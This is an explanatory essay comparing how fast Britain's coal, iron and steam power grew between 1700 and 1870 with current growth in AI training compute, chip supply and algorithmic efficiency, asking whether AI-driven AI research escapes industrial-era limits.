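# Why coal, steam and iron took decades to double, and whether AI research by AI escapes the same limits

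## The two feedback loops and what it would mean to escape a limit

A feedback loop is a process that uses its output to make more of that output, or to make it faster. Britain's coal, steam engine and iron industries formed one between about 1700 and 1870. Coal fuelled steam engines and iron furnaces. The engines pumped water out of coal mines and blew air into the furnaces, and the furnaces supplied iron for more engines. Britain became the first industrial economy in this period, yet its output of coal and iron took decades to double.

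AI development has a similar loop. Engineers use computing power to train AI models, and the models now help them write better training software and design better chips, which make stronger models possible. Some researchers expect this loop to run far faster than any industrial one. Others expect it to hit limits of its own, such as a shortage of chips. The history of coal is a useful guide because we understand fairly well what slowed its growth. People had to sink shafts, haul heavy goods, train craftsmen and try out new engines one at a time. Each of these constraints may or may not have a counterpart in AI research.

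### Coal, steam and iron

The loop began with flooded mines. Britons had long burned coal to heat their homes, make salt and fire bricks, and miners dug deeper as demand rose. The deepest pits reached 50 metres by the end of the seventeenth century, 100 early in the eighteenth and 200 by 1765, according to *The Triumvirate* (2021), a historical essay on the three industries. Water seeped into all of these pits. *The Revolution in Mechanical Power* (Munro, 2012) describes shafts of more than 100 metres as far too deep for any pump that horses or waterwheels could drive.

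In 1712 the inventor Thomas Newcomen put a steam-driven pump to work at a Staffordshire colliery. A coal fire boiled water, and the steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. Cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a pivoted beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod in the shaft. Each stroke raised about ten gallons of water.

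The engine burned a great deal of coal because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to reheat it. At a coal mine this hardly mattered. Munro holds that the engine was economical only there, where coal had no transport costs. That is probably too strong, since *The Triumvirate* cites fragmentary evidence of Newcomen engines at Cornish tin mines, far from any coalfield. But the savings at a colliery were large. At Griff, near Coventry, raising water with horses cost £900 a year, while an engine did it for less than £150, not counting the purchase price. The engine, which ran on coal, also let miners reach deeper coal.

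Steam engines at first helped iron furnaces indirectly. A blast furnace needs a strong draught of air, and waterwheels worked the bellows, so a typical furnace ran only from October to May, when the streams were full. In the early 1740s, the ironmaster Abraham Darby II installed a Newcomen engine at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire to pump water back upstream, which let the furnace run all summer. Later engines blew the air in directly.

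Coal also went into the furnace itself. Darby's father had taken over the Coalbrookdale works in 1708 and smelted iron there with coke, which is coal baked to drive off impurities. Other ironmasters used charcoal made from wood. A blast furnace produces pig iron, a crude and brittle metal. In the 1780s, a method called puddling made it possible to turn pig iron into tougher wrought iron without charcoal. Workers stirred the molten pig iron over a coal-fired hearth.

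Iron completed the loop because steam engines and coal mines used it. Newcomen's first cylinders were brass, but engine builders soon switched to cheaper iron, and by 1722 Coalbrookdale was casting whole cylinders. It sold only ten by the end of the decade. In the 1770s John Wilkinson's boring machine made cylinders accurate enough for James Watt's engines. Watt's 1769 patent covered a separate condenser, which saved fuel by keeping the main cylinder hot. Iron also went into pumps and, later, into rails for the wagons and locomotives that carried coal.

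Much of Britain's coal was never part of this loop. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* argues that industry mostly burned coal for heat, and that steam engines made a significant difference only after the industrial revolution was well under way. Munro cites figures showing that output grew about twelvefold between 1560 and 1700, before Newcomen's steam engine existed. Growth in coal output is therefore weak evidence for strong feedback, because people would have mined coal to heat their homes anyway.

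### AI models and the chips that run them

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until it performs well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. *Research compute* is the computing power a developer spends on experiments, such as small trial runs of a new training method, rather than on final training runs or serving users.

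*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

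The **software loop** is AI improving AI algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed stock of chips. In one round, a model writes code and runs experiments, some of which reveal a better way to train models. The developer uses it to train a stronger model on the same chips, and the stronger model does the next round of research.

Parts of this already happen. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving algorithms, found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications inside the company's Gemini models. The change sped up that piece of code by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But people still do some of the work in each round. According to *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's Claude models can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remain well behind them at choosing which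 goals to pursue.

In the **hardware loop**, AI, or the money it earns, leads to better chips and more of them, which run and train more AI. One way AI can do this is by helping to design chips. Google also adopted a circuit change that AlphaEvolve proposed for its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a later example to Google DeepMind (2026) as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI. A similar loop existed before modern AI, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip-design tools.

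In the other path, a better model brings in revenue or attracts investors, and the developer uses the money to buy more chips. The same caution applies here as with coal. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment, rather than revenue, pays for most of AI developers' spending. A growing stock of chips therefore reflects investors' hopes as well as what AI has earned so far.

The two loops differ most in what it takes to put an improvement to use. A better training method is code, which a developer can copy to every machine it owns for almost nothing, but a better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips. For this reason, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits the hardware side into chip technology, which it treats as mostly a matter of thinking, and chip production, which also needs physical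 labour and machinery.

This difference affects the *cycle time*, the time one round of a loop takes, from an output to the further output it makes possible. For coal, a round included casting an engine, hauling it to the pit, assembling it, draining the mine and digging out the newly accessible seam. A round of the software loop runs from one model's research to a successor that is good enough to do research itself. A round of the hardware loop also includes manufacturing and installation. Cycle time matters even when a developer has plenty of resources. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), extra research effort speeds up a self-reinforcing loop only up to a point. After that, the loop can go faster only if the rounds get shorter or the feedback gets stronger.

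### Three meanings of "escape"

METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or progress that needs no humans at all. "Escaping the limits of the industrial revolution" is similarly ambiguous, and in practice AI research could escape them in one sense but not another.

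**Doubling faster** is the most modest way to escape a limit. A quantity's *doubling time* is how long it takes to double at a steady growth rate. If AI capability doubles in one year and coal output took thirty, AI has the shorter doubling time, whatever the reason.

**Escaping a particular limit** is different, and coal is the best example. Before coal, people got nearly all their heat from wood and most of their mechanical power from human and animal muscle. Both depended on plants, and therefore on land. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that plants could have supplied the whole United Kingdom with the energy of at most about 40 million tons of coal a year, much of it out of human reach. Economists of the time, including Adam Smith and David Ricardo, expected growth to gradually end as land ran short, but coal allowed Britain to avoid that problem.

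It did so without making the economy grow much faster. In the estimates Wrigley uses, output per head rose by 0.31% a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 0.35% a year between 1780 and 1801. Wrigley's point is that growth didn't slow, even though by the early nineteenth century the population was growing fast enough to double in little more than forty years. A clear rise in the growth rate came only in the middle decades of that century, long after Britain had found a way past the limit of land.

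**Accelerating without end** is the most dramatic meaning. It requires each doubling to take less time than the one before, and a feedback loop doesn't guarantee that. In a small example from Davidson and colleagues, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and 2 of those go back in as new input, so inputs grow by 1%. If everything doubles, 400 units produce 40, of which 4 go back in, and inputs still grow by 1%. The loop is working, but growth is only steady. For growth to accelerate, doubling the input has to more than double the output.

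Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* only if it would occur without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. AI progress that speeds up because investors are buying chips ever faster doesn't qualify.

Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration to level off eventually, for instance as a technology nears physical limits, so "without end" shouldn't be taken literally either. In Burtsev's model, the feedback within a single line of research can likewise amplify itself for a while, until the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs it. The question is whether an acceleration could last long enough to matter. Saying that it could is still a much bigger claim than saying that the doubling time is short.

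A loop can have a short doubling time without amplifying itself. If an AI developer's research output is strictly proportional to its chips, and chip factories double its supply every year, its research output also doubles every year, thirty times as fast as an industry that doubles every thirty years. But that growth still depends on the factories, and the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. Burtsev concludes more generally that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop is amplifying itself. A developer can speed up research by buying more compute, and a self-amplifying loop may start too slowly to distinguish from ordinary progress.

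### When a limit binds

An input limits a feedback loop if the loop can grow no faster than that input does. This is a more useful test than whether the input is scarce, because every industry needs scarce inputs.

Charcoal was once a binding limit on British iron output. A typical eighteenth-century furnace produced 300 tons of iron a season, and keeping it in charcoal took about six square miles of woodland, cut and regrown in rotation. With furnaces of that kind, iron output could grow no faster than the woodland set aside for it. Coke removed this limit on smelting, and by the 1790s charcoal furnaces smelted only about a tenth of British iron. The forges that turned pig iron into wrought iron still needed charcoal, so the limit remained at that stage until puddling removed it.

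Removing one limit often exposes another, and Anthropic expects something similar in its own work. If Claude writes code faster than the staff can review it, human review becomes the bottleneck. The output of reviewed code could then grow no faster than the hours people have for reviewing.

A single saving raises output once, but growth then falls back to the pace of the scarce input, so the loop hasn't escaped its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, where perfecting the code can at most double the output. The AlphaEvolve result is also limited. If speeding up one piece of code by 23% cut training time by only 1%, that code took up roughly a twentieth of the total, and even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. When savings continue, output can keep growing faster than the scarce input. As long as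 engineers kept reducing the coal an engine burned for each gallon of water it raised, the amount of water pumped could grow faster than the amount of coal burned.

The software loop by definition runs on a fixed stock of chips. By this test, if research compute is the binding limit, the amount of useful research can't grow, no matter how many AI researchers the developer sets to work. Progress would continue, but only as fast as a constant research effort allows, and going faster would require making more chips. However, better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, much as better engines burned less coal for each gallon of water they raised. Whether research compute binds therefore depends on how quickly that need falls and how well good researchers can manage with fewer experiments.

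## How fast coal output, steam power and iron grew

Britain's coal output had a doubling time of nearly forty years between 1700 and the 1830s. Iron output barely rose until the second half of the eighteenth century, then doubled every decade or two. Steam power doubled every eleven to fourteen years.

To find a doubling time, count how often the quantity doubled between two dates and divide the years by that number. Coal output rose from about 3 million tonnes in 1700 to 31.5 million in 1831, or 10.5 times. Three doublings would have multiplied it by 8 and four by 16, and a factor of 10.5 works out at 3.4 doublings. Dividing 131 years by 3.4 gives about 39 years, which is growth of 1.8% a year. As a formula:

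doubling time = years × ln 2 ÷ ln(final quantity ÷ initial quantity)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The same formula gives every doubling time in the table. Where historians give only a decade, the calculation uses the middle of that decade.

| Quantity | Period | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, million tonnes a year | 1560s to 1700 | 0.23 | 3.0 | 36 years |
| Coal, million tonnes a year | 1700 to 1831 | 3.0 | 31.5 | 39 years |
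| Coal, million tonnes a year | 1831 to 1854 | 31.5 | 65.7 | 22 years |
| Coal, million tonnes a year | 1854 to 1867 | 65.7 | 106.2 | 19 years |
| Pig iron, tonnes a year | 1700–09 to 1740–49 | 24,000 | 26,500 | 280 years |
| Pig iron, tonnes a year | 1750s to 1800 | 28,000 | 180,000 | 17 years |
| Pig iron, tonnes a year | 1800 to 1850 | 180,000 | 2,500,000 | 13 years |
| Steam, horsepower installed | 1760 to 1800 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 14 years |
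| Steam, horsepower installed | 1800 to 1830 | 35,000 | 160,000 | 14 years |
| Steam, horsepower installed | 1830 to 1870 | 160,000 | 2,060,000 | 11 years |

### Coal

*The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (Allen 2023) gives the figures for the 1560s and 1831. The 39-year doubling time is for Britain, which had the most successful coal industry in the world and by 1831 mined nearly five times as much coal as the United States, Germany, France and Belgium combined.

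Coal output grew no faster in the first century of steam than before it. It doubled about every 36 years between the 1560s and 1700 and about every 39 years in the first century of steam, a difference well within the error of the estimates. *The rise of coal* (Warde, 2025) describes a gradual rise of well over 1% a year, perhaps reaching 3% in the reign of James I (1603–24). At 3% a year, output doubles in 23 years. The industry as a whole did not keep up that pace for long until the mid-nineteenth century.

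The later speed-up is clear in the annual figures, which begin in 1854. Output rose from 64.7 million British tons that year to 104.5 million in 1867, according to *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series in the American economic database FRED. (A British ton is 1.6% heavier than a tonne.) Output had barely changed by 1858, at 65.0 million tons, but then jumped to 84.0 million by 1860. Much of that 29% rise may have been real, but such a sudden increase after four flat years could also reflect better counting.

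Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, report a twelvefold rise in annual coalfield output between the 1740s and the 1860s. Output therefore doubled about every 33 years, an average that covers both the slow and the fast growth. Clark and Jacks credit rising population and incomes, cheaper transport, lower taxes and demand from ironworks, while the historian Michael Flinn stressed technical advances in mining. The doubling times are the same under either explanation, but they don't measure how much of the growth came from the steam engine.

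Historians have to piece together total coal output for the years before 1854. The best-documented coal is probably what was shipped by sea from Northumberland and Durham, since the mine owners loaded all of it along two short stretches of river and the government taxed it heavily when it landed near London. But Warde notes that this region supplied only about half of English and Welsh output between 1560 and 1700. Much of the rest went to customers near the pit, and such sales leave fewer records.

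Such errors have little effect on a doubling time measured over a long period. If the true figure for 1700 was 20% lower than 3 million tonnes, coal output doubled every 35 years up to 1831, and if it was 20% higher, every 42 years.

### Iron

Iron output grew much less steadily. *The Revolution in Metallurgy* (Munro, 2012) gives estimates of English pig iron output by decade. As blast furnaces spread in the sixteenth century, output rose from 1,200 tonnes a year in the 1530s to 17,800 in the first decade of the 1600s, doubling every 18 years. Growth then nearly stopped, with output reaching 24,000 tonnes a year a century later and 26,500 in the 1740s, more than thirty years after Abraham Darby first smelted iron with coke. At the growth rate of those last four decades, output would have taken 280 years to double.

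Figures by the historian Philip Riden, cited in Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, show the take-off, with iron output rising from 28,000 tonnes a year in the 1750s to 180,000 in 1800 and 2.5 million by 1850. The same article's figure for the first decade of the 1700s, only 2,500 tonnes a year, is probably a mistake. It is a tenth of Munro's figure, and it would mean that the 76 furnaces Munro counts in that decade made about 33 tonnes each, when furnaces of the time made around 300. It would also mean that iron output doubled every 14 years from the time Darby began to use coke.

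British iron output probably sped up much more sharply than its average doubling time of 17 years between the 1750s and 1800 suggests. King (2018), in *The zenith of iron and the transition to mild steel*, writes that production "grew little between about 1620 and 1780" because charcoal held it back. New coal-based methods of making wrought iron then allowed a sudden expansion from 1785. Historians usually quote a figure of about 68,000 tons for pig iron output in 1788. Growth from that level to 180,000 tonnes by 1800 implies a doubling time of under nine years.

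That burst didn't last. Estimates for 1815 range from 344,000 to 373,000 tons, which means output doubled every 11 or 12 years between 1788 and 1815. From then until 1850, it doubled every 12 or 13 years. Part of the increase came from larger furnaces. Munro estimates that the average furnace made about 350 tonnes a year in the 1750s and 1,500 by 1815.

King has estimated the output of puddled wrought iron for the years after 1850. It rose from 2.6 million tons in 1861 to 4.1 million in 1870, a doubling time of between 13 and 14 years, although it was no higher in 1869 than in 1864. King multiplied the number of puddling furnaces in each region by the typical output of a furnace there in the 1880s. This method doesn't account for owners cutting the night shift, so the short-run ups and downs are less reliable than the trend.

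Historians estimated eighteenth-century pig iron output in much the same way, by counting furnaces and multiplying by the output of a "typical" one. The multiplier was again the weak point, as King discusses in an earlier study, *The Production of the Iron Industry*. A blast furnace ran day and night for months until its lining wore out or its ore, fuel or water ran short. It might then stand idle for a few weeks or a few years. Gunsmill Furnace in the Forest of Dean worked about one year in three, so estimates based on a typical furnace can be badly wrong. King instead calculates how much pig iron the forges must have used, because they worked fairly steadily from year to year.

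The surviving lists of ironworks also have problems. Ironmasters compiled several of them to lobby Parliament, including those of 1796 and 1805, which they made for campaigns against new taxes. King nevertheless considers the lists made before 1788 generally reliable, because many of their entries match surviving business accounts. Their errors tend to be clerical. For example, one list from about 1718 credits Attercliffe Forge near Sheffield with the combined output of three forges, then counts the output of the other two again.

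King calls 1788 an atypical year. Two historians who took their average furnace output from the 1788 list got considerably higher totals for the period after 1750 than other estimates, which suggests that average furnace output was unusually high that year. If so, measuring from 1788 understates how fast output grew afterwards.

Estimates of iron's growth also depend on what historians count. Many once believed that the industry shrank in the eighteenth century for lack of charcoal. Flinn traced this belief to a wildly inflated count of ironworks from 1612, and later work by Riden, Charles Hyde and others supported him. King argues that older historians made the opposite mistake, overstating growth in the industrial revolution by following the rising industries and neglecting the declining ones. When a coke furnace replaces a charcoal furnace, for example, output of coke iron rises but the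 country makes no more iron than before.

### Steam power

Steam power, for example, grew sevenfold between 1760 and 1800, but in 1760 it supplied only 6% of the combined power from steam, water and wind. That total took forty years to double, from 85,000 horsepower to 170,000, and another thirty to double again. Steam did not match water power until 1830. These figures come from estimates by the historian John Kanefsky. His steam estimates, shown in the table, are also used in *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) and *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). They cover engines in mines and factories, not locomotives or ships.

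Growth within the first period was also uneven. *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) describes the spread of steam as quite modest for the first three-quarters of the eighteenth century and radically different in the last quarter. By 1775, collieries had many Newcomen engines, but there were very few outside mining.

The fastest growth in the table, between 1830 and 1870, is also the hardest to measure because the unit changed during that period. Engineers at first rated an engine by the size of its cylinder (*nominal horsepower*) and later measured the power produced in the cylinder (*indicated horsepower*). For older engines the indicated figure was about one and a half times the nominal one, and for the latest high-pressure engines it could be five times. According to Crafts, the series uses indicated horsepower only from 1850. Multiplying the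 1830 figure by one and a half to convert it to indicated horsepower lengthens the doubling time from 11 years to 13.

The 1870 figure may be too low, which would shorten the doubling time again. Kanefsky relied on a government survey of factories. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, checked how complete it was by tracing every fixed steam engine in one county, Suffolk. The 1850 survey, which covered only textile mills, recorded 17 horsepower of steam there, while Bottomley found 66 engines with a total of 697 horsepower. The 1870 survey covered most manufacturing but still recorded only 1,792 horsepower, against Bottomley's 5,186. It was also inconsistent, listing 167 men working in foundries in all of Suffolk but 1,523 in Ipswich, a town in Suffolk.

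Bottomley scales up from Suffolk to estimate that the United Kingdom had 3.3 million horsepower in 1870, 60% more than Kanefsky thought. This may be too high, because small works that an inspector could easily miss may have been unusually common in a farming county like Suffolk. But Bottomley uses cautious assumptions throughout and leaves out the portable engines that many farms hired. If the corrections to the 1830 and 1870 figures are both right, they nearly cancel, and steam power doubled every 10 or 11 years between those dates. Correcting only the 1870 figure gives 9 years, and correcting only the 1830 figure gives 13. Historians probably did miss engines in 1830 too, in which case growth was somewhat slower than the revised 1870 figure alone suggests.

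### Fuel efficiency

Engineers measured the fuel efficiency of a pumping engine by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot per bushel of coal. Newcomen's early engines had a duty of around 4 or 5 million. In the early 1770s John Smeaton reached about 9 million by improving the proportions and workmanship of the same design. Within a few years, Watt's separate condenser raised the duty of the best pumping engines above 20 million. Duty had therefore doubled about every thirty years on average since 1712, but most of the gain came in two jumps.

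Crafts gives the coal needed for one horsepower across a wider range of engines. The figures are given as "per year", but they only make sense per hour. A Newcomen engine before Watt's time burned about 30 pounds an hour, a Watt engine 12.5 and a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5. One horsepower for an hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so if a bushel of coal weighs 84 pounds, the three engines had duties of about 5.5, 13 and 33 million foot-pounds per bushel. These match the pumping tests only roughly, because duty was based only on the water actually raised and Cornish engineers used a heavier bushel. Still, efficiency improved sixfold between about 1770 and 1850, which is again a doubling about every thirty years.

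Steam power doubled about every 13 years between 1760 and 1870. Coal use per horsepower halved every 31 years, so the coal burned in engines would have doubled only about every 21 years if the engines' running hours stayed the same.

Steam engines improved fastest in Cornwall, where coal had to come by sea and was expensive. Engineers there used steam at higher pressure and cut off the supply early in the stroke, so that the steam did more of its work by expanding. They also published their engines' results every month from 1811, which helped them learn from one another. The average reported duty rose from about 20 million in the mid-1810s to more than 50 million in the early 1840s, doubling roughly every twenty years. The duty of the best engines rose from under 30 million to about 100 million, doubling roughly every fifteen years. The average engine was always well behind the best, and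 in the 1810s it was no better than a good Watt engine had been thirty years before.

In the 1840s the duty of Cornish engines levelled off, and the average later slipped back. The usual explanation is that higher pressure and an earlier cut-off started each stroke with a violent jerk that strained the engine and the long pump rods in the shaft. At some point repairs and stoppages cost more than the coal saved.

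The savings were also shrinking. Raising an engine's duty from 20 million to 40 million halves its coal bill. Raising it from 60 million to 80 million is the same gain in duty but saves only a sixth as much coal as the first improvement did. A mine owner would have accepted much more breakage for the first improvement than for the second.

Steam power improved later in cotton mills than in Cornwall. Crafts estimates that one steam horsepower in a typical Lancashire mill cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so thirty years of progress in Cornwall had not lowered the mills' costs. Coal was cheap in Lancashire, and high-pressure steam wasn't worth using there until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. The cost then fell to £13.4 in 1850 and £8 in 1870, with the decline starting just as the Cornish engines stopped improving.

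### What "decadal" should mean

During the industrial revolution, iron output after the 1780s and steam power doubled roughly every decade, but coal output took much longer. Even allowing for the uncertainties, iron usually doubled in 11 to 13 years and steam power in 9 to 15. Coal took nearly four decades to double before the 1830s, and still took about two decades in the 1850s and 1860s.

Which figure to compare with AI depends on the question. Coal's doubling time of 39 years is the best guide to how fast a whole energy supply could grow, but it is a poor measure of how fast the loop of coal, steam and iron grew, because so much coal was used outside it. Iron and steam power were closer to the loop and doubled faster, but they did so partly by replacing charcoal iron and waterwheels. A new method can grow much faster than total output only until it has replaced the old one. By 1870 steam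 supplied about 90% of the power in Kanefsky's estimates, and from then on it could grow only about as fast as demand for power.

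## How fast training compute, chip supply and algorithmic efficiency grow

Developers double the compute they use to train a leading language model about every five months. The combined computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months. British iron output and steam power took a decade or more to double. AI compute is growing this fast mostly because spending on it is rising rapidly, and spending can't keep rising at this rate for long.

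The research group Epoch AI keeps the most complete running record, *Trends in AI*, which it updated in November 2026. Training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

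### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training is rising 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the observed 5× annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and performance per dollar for about a quarter (ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 and ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40).

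This split is approximate because the figures cover different years. Performance per dollar has also risen unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the American company Nvidia.

Developers can also get more compute by running the same chips for longer. Since 2020 the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4× a year, according to Epoch AI. The 3.5× annual growth in cost already includes this, because longer runs cost more. Using a chip for twice as many days uses twice as much of its working life, whether the developer rents or owns it. The rest of the growth in cost, about 2.5× a year, is growth in the value of the chips working on a run at any one time. Multiplying the growth factors gives 1.4 × 2.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2× a year.

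On these figures, longer runs supply about a fifth of the growth since 2020. Epoch AI puts their share at about a third since 2018, a period with a different starting point. Either way, this source of growth will probably run out soon. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but it then commits itself to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of *T* years is worth

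T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3× a year and chips 1.35×, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best training run length is 0.71 years. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6 to 14 months). Leading runs would reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve 10× a year, as some researchers think, the best length falls to under five months.

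If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year, doubling every six and a half months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but that would cost even more.

Much of the money comes from investors and from older businesses such as advertising and software, rather than from the loop. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on their savings.

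According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing 4× a year, and OpenAI's is growing 3×. Four more years of 4× growth would take Anthropic's spending above $10 trillion a year, about a third of current US economic output.

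Epoch AI still expects the current trends to last through 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest models could then use roughly 3,000 times as much training compute as today's. But if training costs rose 3.5× a year for five years, the cost of a $1 billion run would grow to about $500 billion.

If spending on training stopped growing but chips kept improving at the present rate, compute per training run would still double every 1.7 years. That is more than twenty times as fast as coal output grew before the 1830s, but much slower than the five-month doubling cited in most discussions of AI progress. Continued growth at this rate also depends on chipmakers being able to pay for each new generation of chips.

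### The supply of chips

Growth in chip sales has already slowed. The computing power sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT raised demand for chips, and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

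Spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in chip supply than of the growth in training compute. Chip supply grows 2.5× a year and performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, so spending on chips grows about 1.7× a year after inflation. Better chips therefore account for more than two fifths of the growth in supply, compared with a quarter of the growth in training compute.

Training compute can outgrow chip sales for a while because the largest runs can take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew around 4×. The compute a leading run uses per day, which excludes growth from longer runs, grows about 3.6× a year. If the world's stock keeps tripling each year, the share used by a leading run rises by a factor of 1.2 a year. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia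 chips, shows the stock growing 2.3× a year since 2019. At that rate, the share rises by a factor of nearly 1.6 a year.

This can't continue forever either, since a run can't use more chips than exist and most chips are busy with other work. Eventually, training compute can't grow faster than the total stock unless runs get longer or developers use their chips more fully.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

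Measuring algorithmic efficiency takes more guesswork than measuring an engine's duty, which engineers could do directly from its strokes and the coal it burned. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and *benchmarks*, the tests researchers use to compare models, soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best ones.

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. With so few models at each level, the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million times a year. Epoch AI's newsletter uses this example to show why the method is unreliable when there is little data.

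Another approach is to fit a formula relating performance to compute and date to many models at once. In the best-known example, from 2024, Epoch AI analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×.

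That estimate covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, including the training in step-by-step reasoning behind many recent gains. Compute grew as algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who worked on the 2024 study accepts a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption may have biased the result in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

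Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method for newer models. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To measure *k* without mixing in better algorithms, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which a developer had trained with the same data and methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

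The result depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three model families, all of them Meta's LLaMA models. The value from LLaMA 2 gives an efficiency gain of 4× a year, while the value from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Extra compute seems to have helped the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so using their value attributes more of the progress to better algorithms. Together, the confidence intervals for the three families run from 1× to 50× a year.

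Other estimates are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter collected central estimates from studies in 2024 and 2025, and they range from 3× to 20× a year. Its author's best guess, including later training, is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, which corresponds to a halving time between a year and two months. The evidence supports a rate of several times a year but not a particular number.

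### Better algorithms, better data or larger scale

An efficiency gain of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, have broadly similar designs, though they came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI's newsletter discusses two explanations and treats both as important.

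Better data is one source of algorithmic efficiency. Developers once trained models on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more and use AI models to generate some of it. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, though the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but does much less to help developers build a model better than any existing one.

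The other explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training models with old and new designs. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an earlier design called the LSTM in the late 2010s. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute.

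Gundlach's team extended these trends to 10^23 operations and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360× over a decade, or a little over 2× a year. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounted for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Many other improvements together contributed only 2.6×. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as small as 20×, less than the improvement in chips over the same decade.

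The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the team extrapolated the results to a scale 100,000 times larger, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The experiments also left out later training, and the figure for better data came from other studies. The general finding is still plausible, because researchers have known for some time that some designs scale better than others.

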